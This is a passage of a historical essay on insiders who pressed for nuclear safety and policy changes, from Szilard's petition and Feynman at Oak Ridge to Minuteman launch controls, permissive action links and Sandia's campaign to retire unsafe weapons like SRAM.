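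Groves later looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard, even writing to Winston Churchill's science adviser, but found nothing usable. Less famous signers had less protection. Few of them continued in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get clearances and others because they objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two later lists in the same archive file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important." He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible, though the labels alone do not prove it.

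### Uranium in drums at Oak Ridge

Y-12 produced uranium enriched in U-235, an isotope that can sustain a chain reaction if enough of it sits close together, because each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others. Water makes a chain reaction easier to sustain because its hydrogen slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split U-235 more readily. An amount that is safe as dry metal can therefore be dangerous in solution.

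According to *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked*, which retells Feynman's story, the people handling the solution knew the limit on quantity but not the reason for it, and they did not realize that water raised the risk. The title exaggerates the danger. A chain reaction in a drum would probably not have exploded like a bomb, but the radiation could have killed workers nearby.

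Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, noticed the problem on a visit, and in 1944 Oppenheimer sent Richard Feynman, who was 26, to look more closely. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman describes himself as a nobody at the time, but he led a group of four under the physicist Hans Bethe, which puts him at the very bottom of the mid-level ranks. He knew the physics well. *Searching for a response* (2019) notes that he also worked on a proposed "hydride bomb", in which hydrogen would slow the neutrons so that the weapon needed less U-235, the same effect that made Y-12's drums dangerous.

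Feynman thought the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had seen many boxes in one room but had missed another lot on the other side of the wall, and a wall may not stop neutrons. Explore Oak Ridge's *how a 26 year old physicist may have saved oak ridge* adds that Y-12 kept enriched uranium solution in 300- to 3,000-gallon drums in several buildings, and that Feynman calculated the arrangements were potentially unsafe. He worked out safer layouts and checked the blueprints of plants still under construction.

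Feynman first had to get permission to explain the danger to the plant's employees. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* gives a version in which he had been instructed not to tell them. He came prepared to argue that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the employees knew. The officials gave way, and he taught the staff what could go wrong.

The accounts disagree about who deserves the credit and how hard it was. Feynman credited Segrè with the first warning, but Explore Oak Ridge, drawing on a local newspaper article, leaves Segrè out. It also describes Feynman working closely with engineers, Army officers and company managers, and mentions no quarrel over secrecy. *Searching for a response* presents him as a safety supervisor sent to prevent the mistakes of "inexpert technicians", a somewhat unfair description of people who had not had the chance to learn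 the danger. Feynman was a practiced storyteller recalling events about thirty years later, so his dialogue deserves some caution. The main facts, that Oppenheimer sent him and that he devised new storage layouts, do not depend on that dialogue.

### Why the storage changed and the policy did not

Preventing an accident at Oak Ridge also protected the bomb project. *The atomic bomb* (2026) puts the enriched uranium available for the Hiroshima weapon at about 64 kilograms, too little to allow a test first. A chain reaction at Y-12 could have contaminated the plant and delayed the supply. Workplace safety was also already an accepted aim. The Nuclear Museum reports that the National Safety Council honored the project in December 1945 for an injury record about 62 percent better than private industry's. The Chicago scientists, by contrast, wanted the government to give up a military advantage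 that its leaders had spent three years pursuing.

The two requests also went to different people. Managers at Y-12 could move drums on their own authority, and Feynman had a sponsor in Oppenheimer, whose laboratory depended on the plant. Feynman's refusal to accept responsibility had much the same effect as withholding a sign-off, because an officer who overruled him would have had to answer for any accident. Szilard needed a decision from the president, and the men who could have sponsored his petition did not want to. Compton passed it on because procedure required it, and Oppenheimer discouraged it.

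Secrecy made the storage hazard worse, but the Army could remove much of the danger by telling a limited number of people at one plant why the rules mattered. Szilard's petition, by contrast, could gain support only if knowledge of the bomb spread from site to site, which Groves considered a threat to the whole project.

However, Groves's obstruction does not prove that he changed the outcome. The scientists may have failed because they disagreed among themselves. Compton had the Met Lab polled in July, and Daniels reported the results to him in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). The 150 voters were about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled.

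| How to use the weapon | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the way most effective for a quick surrender | 23 | 15% |
| Military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Experimental demonstration in the United States before Japanese representatives, then a new chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
| Public demonstration, but no military use | 16 | 11% |
| No use, and as much secrecy as possible | 3 | 2% |

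These figures support both sides. Only 15 percent chose the most militarily effective use, so Franck and Szilard were not a fringe in wanting something less than an immediate full attack. But 61 percent accepted some kind of military action in Japan as the first step. The most popular choice, a "military demonstration," did not specify whether the bomb could destroy a city. An official could have described Hiroshima as such a demonstration, although the bombing of Nagasaki followed three days later.

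The poll came too late to explain the Interim Committee's advice in June, but the panel's recommendation came in time and mattered more. Stimson had told Truman on June 6 that he had doubts about bombing cities and killing civilians. If the four scientific advisers he had chosen had said that a demonstration might work, he would have had technical support for acting on those doubts. Instead, they gave him a reason to go ahead. Scientists had influence through the official channel, and the panel used it to support dropping the bomb.

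Still, unity among the scientists would probably not have been enough. Bard, who sat on the Interim Committee and outranked every scientist in the project, wrote on June 27 that Japan should receive a preliminary warning, and he failed too. Historians disagree about whether he made the case to Truman in person. Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that he did, but Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that White House appointment logs support the denial. Groves had told Truman in April, in the president's first full briefing on the bomb, that Japan had always been the expected target. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans", though Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice among alternatives. Bard's failure fits Norris's reading better, which implies that the scientists had to stop a plan already under way.

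In July 1945, Stimson pressed Truman to take Kyoto, Japan's old capital, off the target list, and Truman agreed. Stimson could speak to the president directly, and his request left the plan to bomb other cities in place.

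## Launch controls on Minuteman missiles and locks on warheads, 1959–1962

Unlike Leo Szilard, John Rubel had an official role in the process he wanted to change. From 1959 he was an assistant director and then deputy director of defense research and engineering, in the Pentagon office that John Foster later ran during the Sentinel dispute. His office reviewed Minuteman, an Air Force nuclear missile designed to be kept in an underground silo and launched within minutes of an order. In his memoir, *Doomsday Delayed* (2008), Rubel described learning that its launch system was vulnerable to an accidental or unauthorized launch of many missiles at once. During the same years, weapons engineers in New Mexico developed a coded switch that could keep a warhead from arming, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such devices for American nuclear weapons in NATO.

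### How a squadron would have launched

Most of the design details below come from the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Minuteman Flexibility and Safety Study Group* (1961), written by an outside committee under James Fletcher, a physicist who later headed NASA.

The Air Force planned 600 missiles in squadrons of 50. Each squadron had 50 unmanned silos and five launch centers. Each center had two officers on duty and ten silos of its own. Buried cables connected all the squadron's silos and centers, so one surviving center could still reach every silo after an attack.

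When an order came from Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and missiles, the officers in a center would send a coded launch command down the cables. Each silo counted the command as one vote and ignored further votes from the same center. A second vote from a different center started the countdown. If no second vote came, a single center could launch the squadron after a six-hour delay. The squadron could fire its missiles together or in sequence, but it could not fire fewer than 50.

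Officers in the other centers could block a first vote with an "inhibit" command, but this dangerously left the squadron primed. One more launch command from another center would then start the countdown, and someone had to act at each silo to return the squadron to normal. Some centers might not know that it was primed.

The committee was especially worried about a mechanical decoder in each silo, which made the last check of the launch code. The code reached it as a string of 18 electrical pulses, each standing for a 0 or a 1. A wheel moved forward one step for each correct pulse and returned to the start if a pulse was wrong. After 18 correct pulses, the decoder started the countdown.

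There are 2^18, or 262,144, possible strings. The committee's engineers estimated that random electrical noise would produce a new string about every tenth of a second. At that rate, 262,144 tries take a little over seven hours, and the engineers thought the noise would probably have launched the missile after about 15 hours. Moving the wheel took a large current, but they thought a failing power supply could produce it. The committee wanted the decoder to wait at least a minute after a wrong code. At one try a minute, 262,144 tries would take about six months.

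The engineers' main fear was that a fault inside the silo would feed current to the decoder, bypassing the electronic circuits that checked launch messages. They were less worried about noise in the cables because of those checks and because they thought the 56-bit message was long enough. They rated the protection against an accidental launch of one missile unsatisfactory, and the protection against an accidental launch of all 50 marginal.

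People could also defeat the system on purpose. The committee found that one person doing maintenance could access the decoders in a silo, learn the launch codes and, given enough time, generate two votes and launch the squadron's missiles.

The Air Force had set extremely small limits on the probability of a false launch, but the committee gave them little weight. It thought the chance that the designers had overlooked the worst kind of failure was much higher than those limits. Its engineers said the only conclusive test would be "600 poised missiles scattered about the north-central portions of the United States."

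### From Rubel's memo to the redesign

On November 2, 1960, six days before Kennedy's election, Rubel sent a memorandum about Minuteman to the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the development of Air Force missiles, received a copy in December under the heading "Minuteman Operational Characteristics of Concern to DOD." By the end of that month, Air Force staff were writing papers on the missile's "flexibility", meaning the ability to fire fewer missiles or to choose among targets.

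Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in January 1961. On April 15 he wrote to the Air Force secretary about Minuteman's flexibility, and on July 14 he wrote again, this time about "flexibility and safety." Twelve days later the Air Force secretary gave Fletcher's committee its terms of reference. Its nine members came from Bell Telephone Laboratories, Harvard, RAND, Caltech and several government bodies. Herbert Scoville, later of the arms control agency, represented the CIA. The members were cleared to see everything, and none worked for the Air Force division building the missile.

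The safest arrangement the committee considered was to post a guard in a hardened room beside every silo, with a switch that cut power to the missile's igniter. The Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division replied that this would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. The committee settled for a remote version, the Launch Enable System. A motor-driven switch in each silo would interrupt the circuits to the first-stage igniter and the silo door, and officers in the launch center would control it over a network separate from the one that carried launch commands. A false command, whether from a faulty decoder or a disloyal crew elsewhere in the squadron, would then have no effect on a silo whose switch was off.

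The engineers still had to protect the missiles' ability to retaliate, so the switch stayed off only while it received a steady tone from the launch center. If the tone stopped, the missile became ready to launch. The opposite design would have been safer in peacetime, but one explosion that cut a center's cables could have disabled ten missiles. The committee also listed as a weakness that the enable switches were in the same room as the launch controls, which became important later.

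The switches also gave McNamara his flexibility, because a squadron could leave some silos switched off and launch missiles from the rest. But the committee recommended the system first for safety and "secondarily, flexibility." Space Technology Laboratories, the Air Force's technical contractor, estimated that the system would cost $20 million for ground equipment and testing and $10 million for refitting squadrons already built, not counting changes to the missile. A rival design would have cost $55 million on the ground without reducing the danger of accidental launch. The committee could not validate these estimates rigorously, and the final cost may have been much higher.

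SAC worried about delay and sent messages in December 1961 and January 1962 about how Fletcher's changes would affect Minuteman and its schedule. Between those messages, on December 19, Deputy Secretary Roswell Gilpatric signed a memorandum to the Air Force secretary on the missile's safety, flexibility and survivability. Crews eventually got a separate enable control. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer and a severe critic of the Air Force, quotes a 1973 manual in which enabling a missile is a separate step before launching it.

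The first missiles still had serious faults when they went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. According to a 1962 crew checklist that Blair quotes, after one type of alarm about half the conditions for launch were already met, and one more error could start a countdown. The crew could prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes by ordering the missile to calibrate its guidance. After that, Blair writes, SAC could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope the truck would fall in and crush the missile.

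The 1961 file backs up Rubel's memoir on the main points. He objected early, and reviewers with no stake in the missile confirmed that the danger was real. The file doesn't establish that he was the first to see the danger. Its index gives only the subject of his memo, "Minuteman", and lists an Air Force staff note on the missile dated six days earlier.

Fletcher's committee found the Air Force's Ballistic Systems Division cooperative in most respects. The division had spotted some of the faults itself and had brought in Western Electric to look for more, but it was reluctant to recommend changes because it had to have the first missile ready by July 1962. The committee thought every safety feature it suggested could have gone into the design two or three years earlier. SAC had contributed to the early engineering inspections, but the Defense Department's civilian staff and the president's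 science advisers had not, so Rubel's office had taken no part in the decisions while the design was still easy to change.

### Locks for warheads in Europe

The coded switch began as the answer to a different problem. Sandia, the laboratory in Albuquerque that engineered the non-nuclear parts of warheads, was adding devices that kept a warhead from arming until they sensed something typical of its flight, such as strong acceleration. Demolition charges, which soldiers put in place by hand, never experience anything so distinctive. As Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, tells it, a Sandia engineer named Donald Wilkes invented a switch that sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. (Stevens worked at Sandia but not on the locks, and relied on documents and on talks with people who had.)

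In 1960 two of Wilkes's colleagues, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, described the new components to Harold Agnew, who led the weapons division at Los Alamos. That December Agnew went to Europe as scientific adviser to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional panel that oversaw the nuclear program. The United States was supposed to keep custody of the warheads it had assigned to allied forces, and the committee came home very critical of the custody arrangements. Agnew saw that Sandia's switch could help, because an ally who seized a warhead could not readily use it if an American officer withheld the code.

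The new White House was already receptive. On April 6, 1961, it issued a memorandum, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List*, on protecting nuclear weapons in NATO Europe against unauthorized use. Kennedy wondered whether American control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks.

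Many in the military were not persuaded. Three high-level groups studied the question during 1961 and the following winter, one of them under Marvin Stern, an assistant director in Rubel's office. Some studies favored no hardware at all, on the ground that guards and procedures were enough. The weapons laboratories argued the opposite in October 1961 in Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety*. They pointed out that many weapons could now be used within minutes, and that a crew might fire one because of bad local intelligence or a nearby nuclear accident mistaken for an attack. The two-man rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, works well against mistakes but less well against people who mean to break it. The laboratories also warned that a code system might let an enemy disable American weapons.

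Sandia had an advantage in this argument because it could show the switch working. Stevens considers this typical of the laboratory, which liked to demonstrate hardware long before any military user had asked for it. Cotter and Smith carried a 25-pound display of locks and control boxes to and from Washington on commercial flights. The armed services did win a change of name, from the engineers' "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", or PAL.

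On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed an order, The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), that committed the government to buy suitable locking devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, present and future, whether American or allied forces would use it. He chose this from several alternatives that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out a week earlier. The Atomic Energy Commission received an extra $23 million for the work, and in March 1963 the government gave the program top priority, as the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. Sandia ran this work separately from its efforts to protect warheads in fires and crashes. Some officers continued to resent the locks for years as something civilians had forced on them.

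### The zero codes

Kennedy's order did not cover Minuteman missiles in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding on locks for them, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The dispute about SAC setting codes to zero therefore concerns the control panel that crews used to enable their missiles, not the locks Kennedy had ordered.

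Blair commanded such a panel during his Air Force service, which the National Park Service dates to 1972–1974. *Launch Codes for Dummies* (2004) gave the claim in its simplest form, that the secret unlock code was 00000000 and everyone at SAC knew it. When the story returned to the news in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. The Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

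Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the panel has eight thumbwheels for entering a code, and "under normal conditions" the crew keeps them at 00000000. The launch checklist includes turning the enable switch but has no step for entering a code first. The 1978 edition adds that step, and the normal setting is P7 repeated six times. According to a declassified SAC history, the change came about because SAC wanted in 1977 to let one of the two officers sleep on duty, which would save money on crews. To make that safe, SAC removed the enable code from the launch center and replaced the panels, so that a crew would have to receive the code in the launch order.

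In its reply to Congress, the Air Force showed the later panel and said that crews in the 1970s had to receive a code before launching, which was true only from 1977. The denial could still be defended narrowly, because the 1973 manual also mentions a "secure code" that the panel released when a crew member turned the switch, and that code may not have been zeros even if the thumbwheels were. But SAC's history confirms the more important part of Blair's claim, whichever digits were in use: before 1977 the enable code was in the launch center, so a crew needed nothing from outside to enable its missiles. Fletcher's committee had pointed out the same weakness in September 1961.

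### Whether the changes needed these men

Even without Rubel, McNamara would probably have demanded smaller launch groups, because the new administration did not want to fire missiles only in batches of 50. But he could have had them without the safety switch. Of the other designs that Fletcher's committee compared, one gave no added protection against accidental launch and another gave very little. Someone had to insist on safety as a separate requirement before the Air Force built the first squadrons. Without Rubel and the reviewers, the Air Force would most likely still have found the decoder fault, perhaps through Western Electric, but corrected it later, in missiles already on alert.

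It also helped that Rubel was nearly a member of the political leadership. He held the same kind of post that Daniel Fink held during the Sentinel dispute, and could routinely write to an assistant secretary. Even so, it was McNamara who got the committee appointed.

The push for locks could have come from more places. Fred Iklé of RAND had written about unauthorized detonation as early as 1958, in a study listed in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, and the Joint Committee had its own legal reasons to worry about custody. Kennedy would have wanted some remedy even if Agnew had not gone on the trip. The engineers supplied a device that already worked, at a time when several official studies were advising him that he didn't need one, and without it he might have settled for more guards.

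The Minuteman program roughly shows what happened to the same technology when political leaders were less worried. Sandia's switch was available, and the risk of a rogue crew was at least as grave with 50 missiles on one network. But no ally could seize a silo in Montana, so the custody problem that had alarmed Congress did not arise there. Minuteman crews went without an outside code for about fifteen years, until SAC needed one to cut its staff.

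## Sandia engineers and the safety of stockpiled nuclear weapons, 1968–1991

Coded locks protect a warhead from people who might misuse it, but in a fire or crash, heat and broken wires can defeat a switch that nobody has touched. Between 1968 and 1972, engineers at Sandia, the Albuquerque laboratory that developed the locks, designed a way to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating in such an accident. New bombs had this protection from 1976, but older weapons without it stayed on alert until 1990, almost sixteen years after Sandia warned the government about them in writing.

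Bob Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, led the effort to fix or retire the older weapons. Bill Stevens headed the laboratory's nuclear safety department, and Stan Spray ran its tests. Much of this account depends on the history Stevens later wrote. He acknowledged that others might interpret the events differently. The National Security Archive (2022) points out that a complete history would need more on the views of the Pentagon, the military commands and the Energy Department's headquarters.

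### How an accident could arm a bomb

In many older bombs, a direct current turned a switch inside the weapon from "safe" to "ready." The crew would send that current on purpose, but a damaged cable could also supply it.

In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened and its battery switched on. According to the National Security Archive, that bomb went through its normal arming sequence as it fell, except that its safety switch was still set to "safe." Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 set off the conventional explosives in several bombs and scattered plutonium, but caused no nuclear explosion.

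Spray's tests gave reasons to doubt that the switches would always work, even if they had worked every time so far. His group burned and crushed weapon parts and found that charred plastic insulation could begin to carry current. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could flow back and reconnect it. A switch could therefore stay at "safe" while current went around it, and nobody could predict when this would happen.

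### The 1968 standards and three design principles

Carl Walske chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission. In March 1968 he set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation: one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident. Earlier requirements had often given the limit as "one in a million" without specifying what it applied to. If it applied to each weapon, it allowed roughly a one in 100 chance of an accidental detonation in a stockpile of 10,000.

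Spray's findings made the accident limit very hard to verify, because one bomb staying safe in a fire is little evidence that the next one will. The engineers instead looked for parts that would always fail in a predictable way. Some of the ideas came from Project Crescent, a study of a "supersafe" bomb for aircraft on airborne alert. The resulting approach, called enhanced nuclear detonation safety, has three principles.

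- Incompatibility: the arming switch responds only to a distinctive electrical signal that the crew's equipment generates on purpose. A short circuit or a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to imitate it.
- Isolation: a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that fire the detonators. The way through it is blocked by switches called strong links, which have to stay open in severe accidents.
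- Inoperability: the weapon contains a weak link, a part that it needs in order to fire and that fails early in an accident.

In a hot enough fire, the barrier and the strong links will eventually fail, but the weak link fails at a lower temperature, so the bomb can no longer fire by the time current could reach the detonators. The engineers only have to predict which part will fail first, not everything a burning circuit might do. The design doesn't stop the conventional explosive from going off and scattering plutonium. To address that problem, Sandia and Los Alamos recommended a less sensitive explosive in 1972.

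The new understanding soon affected Safeguard, the missile defense system being developed as the successor to Sentinel. In May 1972 the Army's safety committee found unanimously that the system's circuits would not reliably prevent a detonation in an accident. The Army's project office appealed to Walske and showed him a looser standard than the one he had set. Stevens, who was present, told him that Sandia's tests suggested the hardware would behave unpredictably. Walske ordered a special assessment, and Sandia analyst Jack Hickman found that a short circuit from a generator could burn open a normally closed safety switch in the Sprint interceptor and trigger its launch functions.

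The program corrected that fault before deployment. Where there was no time for a redesign, new rules barred crews from connecting the warhead until just before they lowered the missile into its silo. In this case, staff got their way within about two years. The safety study was a required step, the missile was not yet in service, and Walske was defending his own standard.

### Peurifoy's review and the Fowler letter

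Peurifoy took over weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the weapons already in service and concluded that those carried by aircraft needed attention first. He proposed refitting four types of bomb. His superior, vice president Glenn Fowler, agreed and became his sponsor.

Sandia's top managers were the first to reject the plan, which a colleague presented to them on February 1, 1974. Vice presidents Tom Cook and Al Narath argued that a refit would suggest Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money was better spent on research. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's military division. According to Stevens, Graves and his staff received the proposal passively, and Fowler and Peurifoy decided to put their concerns on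 record.

Fowler signed the letter on November 15, 1974. The text is in the appendix to Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985). Fowler wrote that designers had expected most of these weapons to be stored for long periods, but that the military had kept many of them on alert since the early 1960s. All the aircraft-delivered weapons then in service had shortcomings by current accident standards. Fowler asked the government to retire or refit seven types and replace four over the next decade. Stevens adds that, until then, Sandia wanted the defense secretary to be told of the risk and alert operations with these weapons to be limited to missions "absolutely required for national security reasons."

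Fowler's letter to Graves is mild in tone, though it has a reputation as a bombshell and some people in the Pentagon called it "the Halloween letter." Fowler suggested that the urgency of the safety question might help advance a broader modernization plan, and he offered Sandia's help. He also cited a letter he had received two months earlier, in which Graves suggested that requirements for future weapons should cover stray electrical signals. Graves already accepted Sandia's reasoning for new weapons, and Fowler asked him to apply it to weapons the military already had.

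The letter named the weapons and the fault, and Sandia sent numbered copies to Graves and to the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two laboratories that designed the nuclear parts of weapons. Officials who had only heard a briefing could later say they had misunderstood it or had never been told, but Peurifoy later wrote that the letter had destroyed plausible deniability. The letter also protected Sandia. In March 1989 Peurifoy asked Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had adequately told the government about its concerns over the years, and they concluded that it had.

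### Briefings, studies and a partial yes

The Pentagon formally answered Fowler's letter in May 1975 by approving a joint safety study of the whole stockpile, with working groups from each military service and the civilian weapons agency. Stevens called the response to the letter "mostly delaying actions in the guise of requiring detailed safety studies," but he praised the quality of this study. Spray and his colleague Jay Grear persuaded the participants to use one definition of modern safety and one scale for ranking hazards, so the study at least gave Sandia and the services a common basis for argument.

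Spray also began giving what became known as the burned-board briefings. In a secluded part of a Sandia building, he showed visitors weapon parts damaged in tests and real accidents and explained how current could get around the switches. Graves and Don Cotter both came, and both reacted angrily. Cotter, the former Sandia engineer who had carried the laboratory's locks around Washington in the early 1960s, now held Walske's old job.

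By mid-1985, Sandia had given about 245 briefings to some 2,200 people. About 800 of them were from outside the laboratory, including service secretaries, generals and members of Air Force advisory panels. The total audience reached about 5,000 by 1990. Since most of the audience up to 1985 worked at Sandia, the briefings probably changed how the laboratory designed weapons more than how the Air Force handled them. They did have some effect outside Sandia. Colonel Richard Brodie, Cotter's executive secretary, soon had the less sensitive explosive made mandatory for the one new bomb then in development. By 1977 Brodie was working for Peurifoy and had drafted a plan to modernize the stockpile.

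The Energy Department adopted a version of the plan in 1978, and the Pentagon replied in March 1979. The table compares the Pentagon's reply, which Sandia National Laboratories reprinted, with Fowler's earlier requests for some of the same weapons.

| Weapon | Fowler's request, 1974 | Pentagon's reply, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| B28FI strategic bomb | Replace | Refit |
| W25 warhead on the Genie air defense missile | Retire or refit | Refit, subject to cost and feasibility |
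| Early versions of the B61 bomb | Retire or refit | Rebuild at the factory |
| B53 bomb | Retire or refit | Refit, subject to cost and feasibility |
| B57 tactical bomb | Replace | No refit, because B61s would take over alert duty |
| W69 warhead on the SRAM missile | Retire or refit | No refit for now, pending Air Force studies |

The reply said that safety features in new weapons should have first priority. Limited money and factory capacity delayed even the refits that the Pentagon accepted. The B28 work, for example, started a year late because of problems with production funding. A presidential task group reviewed the improvement program in 1985, more than five years after it began, and was distressed by its slow progress. The group's members included Harold Agnew, who had proposed using Sandia's locks in Europe and had received a copy of Fowler's letter. The group recommended a presidential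 directive on weapon safety, but the White House never issued one.

Opponents had some serious arguments. The White House budget office estimated that refitting the Air Force's two most common bombs would cost $360 million, and the military expected that money to come out of its budget for new weapons. A safety device can also make a weapon fail when it is needed. During the 1960s, Livermore spent four years trying to repair a safety mechanism in a Navy missile warhead, and the Navy eventually had to replace every one. The services thought their handling rules were good enough, and there were far fewer major accidents after the Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968.

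The strongest evidence against that confidence was a fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in September 1980. A B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons burned on the ground, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, told senators in 1988 that with a different wind the result could have been worse than Chernobyl.

### What Peurifoy could refuse to sign

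A new bomb or warhead could not enter the stockpile until Sandia formally released its main assembly. *Command and Control*, the journalist Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapon accidents, reports that Peurifoy refused to sign the release for any new weapon without the safety features. By Peurifoy's own account, the first bombs built on the three principles entered service in 1976. The first that also had the less sensitive explosive followed in 1979, and the first missile warhead with both entered service in 1981.

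The threat was credible, but Peurifoy's customer was not hostile to the idea. Fowler's letter shows that by 1974 the requirements for two new weapons called for protection against stray signals. Peurifoy noted that the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they did not require changes to its aircraft, extra work for crews or Air Force money. The civilian agency paid for new bombs. His signature probably mattered most when a project was late or overweight and its manager might have asked for an exception.

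The aircraft still needed equipment to generate the distinctive arming signal. When Strategic Air Command finally agreed to put locks on its bombs, its bombers needed new cockpit control boxes, which Sandia was to produce. Peurifoy quietly had the signal generator built into the boxes too. Schlosser called this "a bit of devious behavior." The addition made the weapons safer, but it also denied the Air Force a say in a change to its own aircraft, and a less careful engineer could use the same method to make a harmful change.

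Peurifoy could ask the Pentagon to refit a bomb that was already on an aircraft, but he could not stop the Air Force from flying it.

### The missile that stayed on alert

SRAM was a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried to attack targets such as air defenses. Fowler's 1974 letter had listed its W69 warhead. The Pentagon's 1979 reply deferred a refit while the Air Force studied the warhead's safety and a possible successor missile. According to a timeline that Stevens reproduces, several replacement projects then ended without producing a new missile. Each project gave the Air Force a reason not to spend money on the old one. In the late 1980s, Strategic Air Command still had about a thousand SRAMs on alert bombers.

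In February 1988 Peurifoy, by then a vice president, wrote to Troy Wade, the acting assistant energy secretary for defense programs. He asked Wade to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body joining the Defense and Energy departments, to Sandia for a briefing. Wade did not answer. In March, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with the energy under secretary. The under secretary agreed that it was serious, said that both cabinet secretaries should have heard about it, and assigned it to Wade.

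A separate dispute gave Peurifoy another opportunity. Ted Dobry, an Energy Department employee, had been complaining about the department's safety procedures, and the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger accident gave officials a reason to order a management review. Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer who had served on the National Security Council staff, led the review under contract. His panel, which used SRAM as its main example, concluded that attention to safety had waned and that the potential for an accident would remain "unacceptably high" until the issues were resolved. It recommended a committee to bring safety problems to the council and keep the secretaries informed.

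The panel was less independent than it looked. Peurifoy was its technical adviser, Stevens was a consultant and Brodie was its executive secretary. Opponents had reason to see its findings as Sandia's own case, although later reviews supported its view of the missile. Moe briefed the findings around the Pentagon in 1988 with little result. In early 1989, Welber signed another letter about the missile as one of his last acts as president. His staff had addressed the draft to the under secretary, but he softened the wording and sent it to Wade to preserve good relations. It also went unanswered.

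The break came through Congress, partly by luck. On April 26, 1989, Senator John Glenn of Ohio visited Sandia while campaigning in New Mexico for a colleague. Peurifoy briefed him and, when Glenn asked, said that James Watkins, the new energy secretary, did not know about the problem. Glenn was about to travel with Watkins and promised to raise it. The department soon hired Moe again to brief Watkins and the new defense secretary, Dick Cheney.

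Peurifoy nearly missed the briefing, although Moe had insisted he attend. Sandia's executive vice president refused to advance the travel money, and its new president, Narath, wanted him at a staff meeting instead. Narath, who had opposed the first refit proposal in 1974, eventually relented.

Despite Watkins's support, military officers on the two departments' staffs resisted mentioning the missile in the annual safety report to the president. Robert Barker, who held Cotter's old post in the Pentagon, insisted that a new joint study express the danger as a probability. Sandia and the Energy Department had long argued that this was impossible, because nobody could predict how the old circuits would behave in an accident.

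In the spring of 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress that they were concerned about SRAM, Livermore's director most strongly. On May 25, R. Jeffrey Smith reported in the *Washington Post* that the Pentagon had decided to keep the missile on alert. About two weeks later Cheney ordered it off alert temporarily. In July the joint study found the missile's safety inadequate, even with Barker's method. Cheney made the order permanent in December. Stevens gave some of the credit to "serendipity plus a leak to the media" and dismissed the idea that the laboratory directors had forced the decision. He was too harsh on the directors, since Smith's article used their testimony, but they had spoken only when Congress questioned them.

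In June the House Armed Services Committee had appointed three physicists to review weapon safety: Sidney Drell, Charles Townes and John Foster, the former Pentagon research director from the Sentinel dispute. Cheney had already removed SRAM by the time they reported in December, so the Drell panel was not responsible for that decision. Its report gave the public the first broad account of how the government managed weapon safety and recommended the new safety features for the whole stockpile. Drell told Congress that people in the laboratories had raised the alarm but had "no effective way" to get their concern to top officials. In 1991 Cheney and Watkins signed a joint policy on nuclear weapon safety, as the panel had proposed.

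### How much of this was Peurifoy's doing

New weapons had the safety features within about two years of Fowler's letter, while SRAM waited almost sixteen. The same people argued for the same engineering in both cases, but Peurifoy had sign-off only on new weapons. The comparison is imperfect because adding a feature during design also costs less than adding it to a thousand missiles in service. But cost does not explain why SRAM stayed on alert, since taking it off required no new hardware and Cheney eventually did it with an order.

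Spray and Moe both said later that nothing would have changed without Peurifoy. They were his allies, and they gave him too much credit for the early work. Walske had set the standards and Sandia's safety department had worked out the three principles before Peurifoy took up the cause. Their claim is more convincing for the years after 1974, when he kept raising the subject through four presidencies and made sure that Moe and Glenn heard about it.

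Ordinary turnover in the stockpile accounted for much of the remaining improvement in safety. By the late 1980s most of the weapon types in Fowler's letter had left service or been replaced by newer ones. This helped largely because the replacements had the new safety features, so some of the credit belongs to the people who insisted on them.

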